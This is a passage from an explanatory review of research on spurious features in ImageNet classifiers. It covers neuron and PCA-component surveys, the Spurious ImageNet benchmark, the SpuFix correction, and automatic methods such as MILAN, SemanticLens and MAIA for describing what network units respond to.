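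The limit of five neurons per class also leaves cues undiscovered. In the first survey, each of the five ranks contained at least 19 spurious neurons, and the fourth and fifth ranks contained more than each of the first three. Singla and Feizi concluded that a thorough search may need to include lower-ranked neurons. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the method found no spurious cue for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet's classes, which was one reason they developed SpurLens. For those classes, the survey shows only that none of the top five neurons was judged spurious. Ranking neurons by their average over a whole class can also miss a cue that matters only for a subgroup of its images.

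A neuron's importance in the robust network also does not reliably predict how much its cue affects a standard network. Neuron 925 is among the five most important neurons for several animals found in or near water, and is spurious for all of them. Adding noise to the region it marks reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 41.5 points for "drake" and 27.7 for "hippopotamus", but by only 4.6 for "black swan" and 3.1 for "red-breasted merganser", even though it is the most important neuron for the merganser. This may be because importance measures a neuron's contribution to one class without comparing it with the neuron's contribution to rival classes. A neuron that adds about the same amount to the scores of several water birds does little to separate them.

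Whether a neuron is labeled core or spurious can depend on one worker's vote. For "Alpine ibex", three workers judged that one neuron focused on a separate object or the background, and two judged that it focused on the animal, so the neuron was labeled spurious.

Cues such as gender or race are even harder to identify, because they have no location of their own for a heat map to mark. Moayeri and colleagues partly got around this when they applied the robust network to CelebA. They kept its neurons fixed and fitted a new last layer to classify hair as blond or brown. The heat maps showed only that some of the important neurons responded to faces instead of hair. But the photographs that activated such a neuron most showed people who appeared to be of one race, and those that activated it least showed people who appeared to be of another. A classifier might therefore associate brown skin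 with brown hair, although the researchers didn't measure whether this caused errors.

The same method also worked on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. The researchers found neurons for a suit and tie that contributed to "male", and neurons for the colour pink that contributed to "female". Fitting a new last layer takes much less computation than adversarially training a whole network for each dataset, but it limits the search to patterns that the network learned from ImageNet.

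All the photographs used to measure the spurious gap contain the object, or at least have its label, so the gap can't be used to identify which of the 630 spurious pairs involve a harmful feature.

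## Surveys of neuron combinations, checked on images without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues surveyed all 1,000 ImageNet classes for harmful features. They looked for cues in combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. They then searched a large photo collection for pictures that showed the cue without the object and checked whether several classifiers still predicted the class.

### Splitting a class score into components

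For an image x, the contributions w_kj × a_j of the 2,048 neurons to class k form a list c(x). Neuhaus and colleagues take the training images of one class, subtract the average list m from each image's list, and run principal component analysis (PCA) on the results. PCA finds the direction in which the lists vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction v_l is a list of 2,048 numbers, one per neuron, so it describes a combination of neurons.

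There are as many directions as neurons, so together they reproduce any list exactly:

c(x) − m = Σ_l p_l(x) × v_l, with p_l(x) = (c(x) − m) · v_l

The logit is the sum of the entries of c(x), plus the bias. Adding up the entries on both sides therefore gives

logit_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + (sum of the entries of m) + b_k

α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × p_l(x)

The last two terms of the logit are the same for every image, so α_l(x) is the amount that component l adds to the class's score, compared with an average image of the class.

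Suppose two neurons contribute 2 and 1 more than average on a photograph, and the directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The first direction has p = 2.2 and its entries sum to 1.4, so its component adds 2.2 × 1.4 = 3.08. The second has p = −0.4 and its entries sum to 0.2, so its component adds −0.4 × 0.2 = −0.08. The total is 3, the same as the sum over neurons, 2 + 1.

Because the analysis uses contributions instead of raw activations, a neuron with almost no weight to the class hardly affects the result, however much its activation varies. The method is best suited to cues that appear in only part of a class, because a cue that was equally strong in every training image would be part of the average and would not show up as a component. For example, 15% of the training images for "hummingbird" show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. The second and third components correspond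 to these two groups.

### Choosing and labelling the components

Nobody can inspect 2,048 components for each of 1,000 classes, so Neuhaus and colleagues kept the 128 with the largest variance in each class. They generated a picture for each component by changing the pixels of a uniform grey image in 200 steps to maximise α_l, with a limit on the total change. They then selected the ten components whose pictures the robust ResNet-50 assigned to the class with the highest confidence. The procedure had not maximised this confidence, so a high value suggests that the pattern alone may be enough to make the classifier predict the class.

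A researcher in machine learning looked at each picture, the five training images with the highest α_l, and heat maps for all six. A component counted as spurious if it met three conditions:

- The generated picture mainly showed something that doesn't belong to the class.
- The five training images consistently showed the same thing.
- The heat maps were mostly off the class object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 spurious components. A second person checked these and removed the ones they disagreed with, which left 322 components in 233 classes (230 in the conference version). The second check couldn't recover cues that the first person had overlooked.

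### Photographs that show only the cue

The components can also be used to find test images. Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs in the public OpenImages collection by α_l for a spurious component. They took the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class and looked for photographs without the object that three ordinary networks (a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B) also assigned to it. They report that the number of such photographs ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car".

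Many of the "hummingbird" photographs showed red flowers, partly because OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders, so Neuhaus and colleagues added feeder photographs from Flickr. All four networks labelled feeders without birds "hummingbird", walls with graffiti "freight car", eucalyptus and other plants "koala", and jets of water "fireboat". In the ten examples they show of each, the probabilities were 78–94% for the feeders, 79–97% for the graffiti, 36–74% for the plants and 53–84% for the water jets.

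Some of the photographs contain an object that has its own ImageNet class. Two show bees on a feeder, but the networks labeled them "hummingbird" rather than "bee". They labeled a photograph of a grasshopper among leaves "koala".

This is the most direct evidence so far that a spurious feature can be harmful. The photographs are real and unaltered, and the object is absent, so it can't have contributed to the prediction. Because networks of different designs make the same mistake, Neuhaus and colleagues blame the training set more than the way any one model was trained.

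The search doesn't show how often a feeder causes the error, because it kept only photographs that misled all four networks. A small test without this filter gives a rough idea. Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs of feeders, ten of canals and buildings without a gondola, and ten of US flags without a pole. They chose these without using the components or any model's predictions. The robust network labelled 6 of the feeders "hummingbird", 8 of the canal scenes "gondola" and 7 of the flags "flagpole".

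A diffusion model was also used to add cues to existing photographs while keeping the rest of the scene similar. After it added water jets to one photograph, the classifier's label changed from "fountain" at 99% to "fireboat" at 86%. The classifier labeled a stone wall a "freight car" after the diffusion model added graffiti. The class's probability also guided the edits, so the label changes were expected. The more informative result is that the edits added graffiti but no part of a freight car.

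### The Spurious ImageNet dataset

To compare models, Neuhaus and colleagues selected 100 of the features, each from a different class, and collected 75 photographs for each. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four networks had to predict that feature's class. These 7,500 photographs make up the Spurious ImageNet dataset.

About a third of the 100 cues are people or parts of people, such as gymnasts for "balance beam", babies for "bathtub" and people for "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera. Others include storefronts for "bakery", handwriting for "quill" and fries for "cheeseburger". The cue for "dumbbell" is an athlete, which is consistent with the arms that appeared in Google's early visualisations of that class. The photographs of athletes without dumbbells indicate that people can be enough to trigger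 the class.

The dataset's score for each class is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen validation image with the object gets a higher probability for the class than a randomly chosen photograph with only the cue. A model that ignores the cue should score close to 1. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a lower score means that the model tends to give higher probabilities to the photographs with only the cue. The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.279 for "flagpole", so it usually gave a flag without a pole a higher probability for the class than a validation image with a flagpole.

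Averaged over the 100 classes, the robust ResNet-50 scored 0.630. Ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet scored between 0.748 and 0.882. More accurate models tended to do better, but a ResNet-101 scored 0.748 while a less accurate ResNet-50 scored 0.851. Vision transformers had no clear advantage over convolutional networks.

Training on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, helped. It has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it is trained to distinguish them from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas. The table gives the mean AUC for three designs.

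| Network | Trained on ImageNet only | Trained on ImageNet-21k, then on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

Most networks lost part of the benefit when they were trained further on ordinary ImageNet, but two Swin transformers improved, one of them from 0.808 to 0.877. Networks first trained on hundreds of millions of web images, including several based on CLIP, mostly scored between 0.86 and 0.92, no better than those trained on ImageNet-21k. Even after training on the larger set, some networks scored as low as about 0.5 on classes such as "bakery", "flagpole" and "wing".

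Part of the difference between models may come from how the photographs were chosen. The selection used a ConvNeXt, an EfficientNet and a ResNeXt, which puts similar networks at a disadvantage. This could exaggerate the improvement for ConvNeXt-L in the table. It is less likely to explain the vision transformer's improvement, because the selection didn't use a transformer.

A model can also have a high AUC and still have a serious problem, because AUC only compares the scores of the two groups. A ConvNeXt-L trained on both datasets scored 0.93 for "quill". Neuhaus and colleagues report in one place that it still labelled 71% of the handwriting photographs "quill", and in another that it labelled 76%. In the probabilities they list for all 75 photographs, "quill" has the highest probability in 62, or 83%. For "puck", the AUC was 0.69, and the network gave that label to every photograph of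 hockey players without a puck. The researchers think it never learned the object because the puck is so small in the training images, when it is visible at all.

The share of photographs that receive the wrong label is easier to interpret. MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues measured this share for six of the classes in *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024). Neither the ResNet-50, with either of its two sets of weights, nor the vision transformer was used to select the photographs.

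| Class (cue in the photographs) | ResNet-50, first weights | ResNet-50, second weights | Vision transformer | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird (red feeders, flowers) | 60% | 37% | 33% | 93% |
| Freight car (graffiti) | 73% | 89% | 83% | 99% |
| Fireboat (water jets) | 67% | 68% | 45% | 64% |
| Koala (plants) | 48% | 51% | 39% | 48% |
| Gondola (houses, canals) | 49% | 73% | 51% | 99% |
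| Flagpole (US flags) | 95% | 97% | 97% | 100% |

All six cues therefore carry over to networks that weren't used to find them, though to very different degrees. The robust model exaggerates the "hummingbird" and "gondola" cues, but not the "fireboat" or "koala" cues. These rates are higher than expected for randomly chosen photographs of the cues, because two networks had already misclassified every picture.

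MaungMaung and colleagues also examined what makes up the "hummingbird" cue. A red flower and a red feeder both got the label "hummingbird", but the same flower in a different colour and a backpack in the style of the red flower did not. In these few examples, neither redness nor the flower's shape was enough on its own. This would explain why feeders, which are often red and partly imitate flowers, trigger the label so well.

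### Removing a component with SpuFix

Since the logit is a sum of components, one can remove a spurious component from it without retraining the network. Neuhaus and colleagues call this method SpuFix:

new logit_k(x) = logit_k(x) − Σ_l max(α_l(x), 0)

Here the sum includes only the components labelled spurious for class k. For one feeder photograph, the robust network assigned "hummingbird" a probability of 94%, and the feeder component added 5.7 to the logit. Subtracting 5.7 would divide the odds by about 300 and lower the probability to about 5%.

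SpuFix doesn't change negative values. A photo of a hummingbird without a feeder may have a negative value for the feeder component, because it shows less of the cue than the average training image, and this still lowers the photo's hummingbird score. The method therefore reduces false alarms but doesn't help the classifier recognise objects that appear without their usual cue.

Other networks have different neurons, so the components first have to be transferred. For each spurious component, a program runs both networks on the training images of the class. It then finds the direction in the second network's contributions that varies most closely with α_l:

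b_l = Σ_x (c̃(x) − m̃) × α_l(x), rescaled to length 1

The tilde marks the second network's contributions and their average. Unlike the original components, these directions aren't necessarily at right angles, so two of them may partly measure the same thing. The program therefore fits the directions jointly by least squares before removing the positive parts. The procedure needs no new labels, and it gives the original components again when applied to the original network.

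For the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. AUC improved for 95 of the 100 classes, rising from 0.279 to 0.819 for "flagpole" and from 0.332 to 0.932 for "bookshop", where the cue is a storefront. Neuhaus and colleagues regard the lost accuracy as mostly a good sign, because cropping removes the object from some validation images of classes like "puck", and the network had labelled those images correctly only because of the cue.

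The gains were much smaller for other networks. A ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet went from 0.803 to 0.819, and VOLO-D5, a strong transformer, from 0.882 to 0.907. The most accurate model in the comparison, a large CLIP-based transformer called EVA, went from 0.919 to 0.925. These networks had less room to improve, and a direction matched to another network's component may capture only part of how they represent the cue. Accuracy hardly changed for most of them.

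The test is somewhat circular, because the same α values select the photographs and determine what SpuFix removes. The 30 photographs collected without any filter avoid this problem. On these, the robust network's errors fell from 6 to 3 for feeders, from 8 to 4 for canal scenes, and from 7 to 0 for flags.

The new labels weren't necessarily better. Neuhaus and colleagues show images of feeders whose label changed from "hummingbird" to "red wine", "lipstick" or "vase", and images of flags whose label changed from "flagpole" to "parachute" or "bow tie". ImageNet has no class for a feeder or a flag, so the network had no correct label to choose. But the probability it gave the spurious class fell sharply, from 70% to 5% on average for the flags, which would matter to a system that rejects uncertain predictions. *Corner Cases* notes that less is known about how well such fixes work when the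 size and position of the object change.

### Single neurons compared with combinations

The survey of single neurons found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, about twice as many features as the 322 found with combinations. Each survey found spurious features in classes where the other found none. The single-neuron survey reported none for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "freight car", "koala" and "dumbbell". At most 187 of the 233 classes from the combination survey can therefore appear in both, so at least 170 classes have a spurious neuron but no spurious component. Both surveys found the water jets for "fireboat".

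The single-neuron survey missed some cues that its network had learned. When Neuhaus and colleagues ran Spurious ImageNet on the robust ResNet-50 that Singla and Feizi had used, its mean AUC was 0.651, about as low as that of their own network. The ResNet-50 also relied on the cues for "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala", which the five neurons inspected for each class hadn't revealed.

This is probably because the two surveys rank their candidates differently. Several of the neurons with the highest average contribution to a class may respond to the same thing, usually the object itself. PCA instead picks out differences between images of the class, and its components are at right angles to each other, so the second can't simply repeat the first.

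For a fair comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues computed the top five components of Singla and Feizi's own network and compared them with its top five neurons. They took the five training images that activated each neuron or component most, then counted the pairs of identical images between different neurons and between different components. The neurons for "badger" had 28 such pairs, and three of the five neurons had exactly the same top images. The components for "badger" had none, and the most for any class was 10, for "lumbermill".

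The components repeated each other less than the neurons did, so they also showed other cues. For "king snake", one component showed hands. For "groom", the components showed the bride, ceiling lights and trees, while four of the five neurons showed nearly the same photographs. The crowd workers had labelled three of those four neurons spurious and one core, and three of the four votes were 3 to 2. For "hummingbird", one of the top five components showed the feeder, but none of the top five neurons did.

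None of this explains why the single-neuron survey found more features in total, but Neuhaus and colleagues say the difference is unsurprising because their criteria were stricter. They required the generated picture to show the cue and both labellers to agree, whereas Singla and Feizi relied mainly on where the heat maps were active and on a majority vote. This explanation fits the shares counted as spurious, which were 12.6% of the inspected neurons but only 3.2% of the inspected components. A component also had to show the cue by itself, so a cue that only supports the object would often fail.

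But the surveys also used different networks, different labellers and different numbers of candidates per class, so we can't tell from the counts alone how much of the difference is due to the criteria. In the comparison on the same network, Neuhaus and colleagues report that components reveal more spurious features when judged by the looser criteria. They give examples but no count. In a clean test, the same people would label both sets under both criteria.

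The larger list is therefore more useful for finding any context that a network takes into account, including cues that matter only when the object is present, while the smaller one is better for predicting false alarms. Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that Spurious ImageNet could be biased towards features that only their method finds, so a network that scores well on it may still rely on other spurious features.

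### Newer models and the same cues

Later studies have used the dataset and its cues to test models that weren't tested in 2023. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) tested several CLIP transformers on 50 of the cues and on misleading images they had found themselves. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the text of each class name, or by using a new last layer trained on labelled images. The text-based method was less vulnerable to spurious features, but much worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with words written in the picture. Larger CLIP models generally did better.

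All the CLIP-based models that Neuhaus and colleagues tested had been trained further on ImageNet. Like the measurements of CLIP's spurious gaps, the newer result suggests that this further training adds to the problem.

Dreyer and colleagues also compared PCA with sparse autoencoders on CLIP's image representations. The autoencoder's features matched 5,363 different labels, while the PCA components matched fewer than 500. This suggests that combinations at right angles to each other can't separate everything a network represents, partly because there can't be more of them than there are dimensions. The comparison doesn't directly test neural PCA, which analyses each class separately and looks at contributions to that class's score.

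Hosseini and colleagues tested five multimodal models on the same 100 classes and found that they depended on context to very different degrees. For "great white shark", the effect of the most influential cue on how often a model recognised the shark ranged from 7.3 points for Qwen2-VL, where the cue was a boat, to 20.7 points for LLaVA, where it was fish. For "indigo bunting", whose cue in Spurious ImageNet is twigs, no cue changed the recognition rate by more than 6.7 points in any model. All these photographs contained the object, so the results don't show whether twigs alone would lead a model to report an indigo bunting.

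*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested vision-language models directly on images without the object. Its program searches for real photographs in which a model reports an object that isn't there, and groups similar ones together. For 380 kinds of object and three models, it found more than 19,000 groups containing 950,000 images in total. Further training on such images reduced false reports in one of the models, PaliGemma.

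Another possible remedy is to have the system recognise when a photograph belongs to none of its classes. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) test a method for this in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using Spurious ImageNet as one of five benchmarks. The method compares an image with typical examples of each class instead of using the classifier's probabilities. It keeps separate examples for training images that were initially misclassified, since these often lack the usual cue. This can help the system match a hummingbird to its class when no feeder is present, and makes it less likely to match a feeder alone to that class. Averaged over the benchmarks, the method improved the AUC for detecting unfamiliar images by 4.7% over the next best method.

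The graffiti cue is still present in a recent model. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained a last layer on DINOv3, a large vision transformer, to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars. They then edited one feature of an image at a time and checked whether the label changed. Editing graffiti could change the label, and so could editing a central view down a receding railway track, a feature Neuhaus and colleagues had not reported for freight cars.

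To correct for the second cue, Bender and colleagues retrained the classifier with edited images. Its average accuracy over the four combinations of car type and track rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. The survey may have missed this cue because tracks matter here for telling two kinds of railway car apart, while the survey was designed to find cues strong enough to trigger "freight car" among 1,000 classes.

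## Automatic descriptions of what units respond to

The surveys in the last two sections depended on people looking at pictures, which limits how many units anyone can check. Automatic methods describe every unit in a layer with a word, a logical formula or a sentence. An analyst can then search the descriptions for "water" or "text" and look only at the units that match.

### Overlap with labelled regions

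The method that started this line of work, *Network Dissection* (2017), treats each convolutional unit as if its job were to outline one visual concept. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes pixel by pixel. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives the usual settings:

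1. A program runs all the images through the network and records the unit's activations.
2. It finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed, and marks the parts of each image where the unit is above it.
3. It compares the marked area with the outlines of each concept over the whole collection:

overlap = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of them)

4. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest overlap, and counts as a detector for it if the overlap is above 0.04.

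The threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it looks, because the marked area covers only about 0.5% of all pixels. If water covers 5% of the pixels, even a unit that responds only to water can't score above 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1. Still, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the best examples reach only 0.30, that few units pass 0.04 even in the most interpretable network, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. It adds that overlap doesn't show whether the network uses the unit to recognise the concept.

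For finding spurious features, the fixed list of names is a more serious limit. A unit can't get the label "bird feeder" unless someone has outlined bird feeders in the collection.

### Logical descriptions

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the overlap score but replaced single names with formulas that join concepts by AND, OR and NOT. It used 1,105 concepts to describe the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. One unit got the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

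There are too many formulas to test them all, so the search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each by one concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. The average overlap rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best score, so some increase was inevitable, and individual cases are more informative. Network Dissection labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. The ten-concept formula raised this to 0.17 and included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, which suggests that the unit responds to sports fields in general.

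Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units and judged 40 of them (31%) polysemantic. The other 88 seemed to respond to something coherent, but for 28 of these, the words in the formula had no obvious connection to each other. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a unit that responds to vertical rails, for which the collection has no label. An analyst who read only the formula would probably have called this unit polysemantic.

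The search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that always finds it under the usual restrictions on formulas. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the earlier method's formulas were not the best.

### Copy-paste tests

Mu and Andreas then used the formulas to work out how to mislead the network. For a given class, they picked a formula that didn't quite fit the class from among those of the units with the largest weights to that class. They edited a photograph to match or contradict the formula, and also tested the edited photograph on an AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161 trained on the same scenes.

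A unit that responds to water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole". Turning the water in a photograph blue changed the answer to "grotto" in many of the networks. Another unit contributes to "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room". This second error didn't occur in the other networks, so it seems to be specific to one model. The first probably comes from the training photographs. The patches also had to be large enough. The igloo worked quite reliably at different sizes and positions, but a patch meant to turn "street" into "fire escape" worked less consistently.

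The water example shows why a detailed description is useful. Water is part of a swimming hole, so a person who saw only the label "water" would mark the unit as core and overlook its dependence on colour. These cases, like the baseball patch, are hand-picked, and Mu and Andreas report no success rate. They also warn against treating a formula as causal proof, or the absence of a formula as proof that a network hasn't learned a concept.

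### Descriptions in ordinary language

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a short phrase for each unit instead of choosing from a list. To train it, the researchers collected the image regions that most strongly activated each of about 20,000 units in seven networks. For each unit, three people described what the regions had in common.

For a new unit, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. If E stands for this set, it looks for the description d with the highest value of

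log p(d | E) − λ × log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe these regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d regardless of the unit. The second term, with λ set to 0.2, favours specific phrases. If "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.08 and 0.001, the scores are −1.70 and −1.14. MILAN therefore chooses "grass near animals", although people would be slightly more likely to say "animals".

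MILAN's phrases matched people's descriptions better than Network Dissection's labels did in all four networks compared. It still made mistakes, especially with things missing from its training data. In one error particularly relevant to spurious features, its output was "athletes" for regions that people described as "the crowd", so it named the context instead of the marked regions. *CoSy* (2024) also points out that MILAN's reliance on its own set of human descriptions limits its use on other kinds of images.

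Researchers can use the descriptions to search many networks for units that respond to a sensitive cue. MILAN's developers examined networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces and found 142 units that responded to unblurred faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on the original photographs. Several of the 142 seemed to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces, so blurring had not stopped the networks from learning such features.

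### Removing units that respond to text

The same researchers tested whether the descriptions can help repair a classifier. They trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 images from each of ten ImageNet classes and printed the correct class name in the corner of half the images. In the test images, the printed name was random and therefore usually wrong. The network classified 58.8% of these correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without misleading text.

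MILAN described 1,024 units, and 300 of the descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers removed these 300 units one after another, starting with those whose individual removal had reduced validation accuracy least. Removing 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. When they ranked all the units the same way, ignoring the descriptions, the gain was less than 1 point, so the descriptions helped identify the right units.

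The 4.9-point gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the misleading images to decide when to stop removing units. Without those images, the gain was 3.1 points. Even 4.9 points is less than half of the accuracy lost to the text. The order in which units were removed may partly explain why the gain wasn't larger. The validation images came from the training set, where printed names were correct, so the text units that the network relied on most would look important and be removed last.

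An analyst who searches the descriptions for "text" must also know already that text is a spurious cue. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) automates more of this search for CLIP. It describes 4,096 components of the model's weights and has a language model, GPT-5-mini, rate from 1 to 5 how closely each description relates to backgrounds or locations. The method then switches off every component rated 3 or higher. This saves an analyst from reading thousands of descriptions, but someone still has to name the kind of cue to look for, and a wrong description can cause the method to switch off the wrong component.

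### Labelling units with CLIP

CLIP can measure how well a picture matches a text, so using it to describe units doesn't require outlined regions or new human descriptions. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng) uses CLIP to score a set of images against a list of words, then gives each unit the word whose scores best fit the unit's activations. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) points out that this names the units but doesn't show how the network uses them.

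SemanticLens takes the images that most activate a unit, crops them to the relevant part, converts each crop into a list of numbers with a CLIP-type model, and averages the lists. The model can also convert text into the same kind of list, so an analyst can type "watermark" and find the units whose averages are most similar. SemanticLens separately estimates how much each unit contributes to a prediction.

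In an audit of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues listed features that should count as evidence for "ox", such as curved horns, and others that should not. The neurons that mattered for the class included some that responded to palm trees, carts and Indian people. The researchers found some of these cues only by looking at units that matched none of the listed features, which suggests that a person should also inspect the unlabelled units in an audit.

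They then generated pictures with the cues but no ox. With one cue at a time, the "ox" scores were easy to tell apart from those of real ox photographs (AUC above 0.98). With all three cues, the AUC fell to 0.91, and the network ranked "ox" among its top five predictions for more than half of the pictures. A cue that looks harmless when tested alone may contribute to an error when combined with others. In 26 further classes, at least some of the important neurons always responded to spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel".

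### An audit of a skin-cancer classifier

Dreyer and colleagues applied the same method to a VGG-16 they had trained to distinguish melanoma from other skin conditions. Dermatologists look for signs such as asymmetry, a ragged border and certain colours. The researchers listed descriptions of these signs, along with cues unrelated to the lesion, and matched both to the network's units using a version of CLIP trained on skin images.

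The network had learned some of the medical signs, including a blue-white veil over the lesion. It also had units for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. Plasters and reddened skin counted strongly towards "other", and rulers counted slightly more towards "melanoma". If these cues work as the labels suggest, the network could miss a melanoma photographed next to a blue plaster.

The researchers tried two corrections. In one, they removed the 40 of 512 penultimate-layer neurons they had labelled as responding to such cues. In the other, they discarded training images with the cues and retrained the network, adding artificial plasters, rulers and red tints to images at random. Both increased accuracy on test images without the cues, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

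To test whether the network still relied on the cues after the neurons were removed, the researchers pasted plasters and rulers from real photographs into clean test images, or tinted the skin red. Removing the neurons had made little difference, and a red tint still reduced accuracy on the non-melanoma images by more than 20%. This is unexpected because a cue for "other" should improve accuracy on those images. The tint may have acted through colour-sensitive units other than those labelled "red skin", which would also explain why removing the labelled units had so little effect.

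Only retraining strongly reduced the network's sensitivity to the cues. The retraining used changes much like those in the test, so the retrained network's advantage may be smaller on real photographs. For this classifier, the labels were more useful for deciding what to change in the training data than for choosing neurons to delete.

### When the label names the wrong thing

Most of these methods start from the images that activate a unit most, so if two things usually appear together, the label may name the wrong one. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat" because cats often sit in them. Another unit responds to spider webs but gets the label "spider".

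Wrong labels can hide the spurious features that an audit is meant to find. For a class of spiders, for example, the spider is the core feature and a web is a spurious one. If a unit that responds to webs is labeled "spider", anyone who sorts the units by label will count it as core.

Bouanani and colleagues add images that the unit does not respond to. For each top-activating image, their program finds the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, that activates the unit less than average. For the web unit, these contrasting images show spiders and insects without webs. The program can use them in two ways. It can show both sets to a vision-language model and ask what only the first set contains, or it can subtract what the two sets share:

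v = p − γ × (p · n) × n

Here p and n are CLIP's representations of a top-activating image and its contrasting image, both scaled to length 1, and γ sets the strength of the subtraction. In a simplified case with one axis for webs and one for spiders, p might be (0.6, 0.8) and n (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "spider" fits better than "web", with a score of 0.8 against 0.6. With γ = 1, the subtraction gives v = (0.6, 0), which matches only "web".

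Each label was tested by generating images from it and measuring how strongly the labeled unit responded, as a percentage of the unit's highest activation on real images. The table gives the averages for 200 units of a ResNet-50. The first column uses labels from a fixed list of class names, and the other two add labels written by a vision-language model.

| Method | Class names only | Plus labels from top images | Plus labels from top and contrasting images |
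|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 28.2% | 32.4% | 34.1% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1% | 36.4% | 38.9% |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 34.4% | 39.1% | 41.2% |

Contrasting images helped at both stages, but the improvements were moderate. The subtraction can also remove too much. For a unit that responds to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in the same surroundings. Subtracting them removed so much of the animal content that the label became "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant".

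Medical images make the problem worse because they look alike. On skin images, the two sets were nearly identical by CLIP's measure, and the full subtraction did worse than CLIP-Dissect. The weaker version did slightly better, though with only 64 units the difference could be due to chance. Several methods labelled one feature after the close-up imaging technique used in its top images. The contrasting images used the same technique, so the new method's label was instead "longitudinal nail streaks", a medically meaningful sign. A misleading label can therefore also make a sound feature look spurious.

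### Generating and removing the named object

If spiders and webs always appear together in an image collection, none of its images can show which one a unit responds to, so someone has to make an image that separates them. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), describes MAIA, a system in which a language model runs such experiments on a unit. The model writes short programs that retrieve the top-activating images, generate new ones from text, or edit existing ones, and then measures how the unit responds. For example, it could remove the spider from a photograph and check whether the activation falls.

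The laboratory's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* reports two kinds of test of MAIA. In one, the team built artificial units whose triggers it knew. In the other, it checked how well MAIA's descriptions of real units predicted those units' activations on new images, and MAIA did better than other automatic methods.

The team also used MAIA to find and remove spurious features in a ResNet-18 trained on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in which the background is a misleading cue. The dataset's designers planted that cue, so the right answer is known and the test is a useful check. It is also easier than a real audit, where nobody planned the cues.

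An agent of this kind depends heavily on its language model. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with GPT-4o for its comparison and had to repeat the experiment for about 10 neurons of a ResNet and 20 of a vision transformer because the first run produced no description. The open models it tried often failed to write working code. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a version that uses locally run models to label sparse autoencoder features in up to 25 rounds of experiments.

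*LINE* uses a simpler loop. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. A small language model receives the names with their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator then produces five pictures of the concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general concept that covers the three with the highest scores. For one neuron, names such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" led to "weightlifting", which scored higher. About a quarter of the final labels were not among the starting class names.

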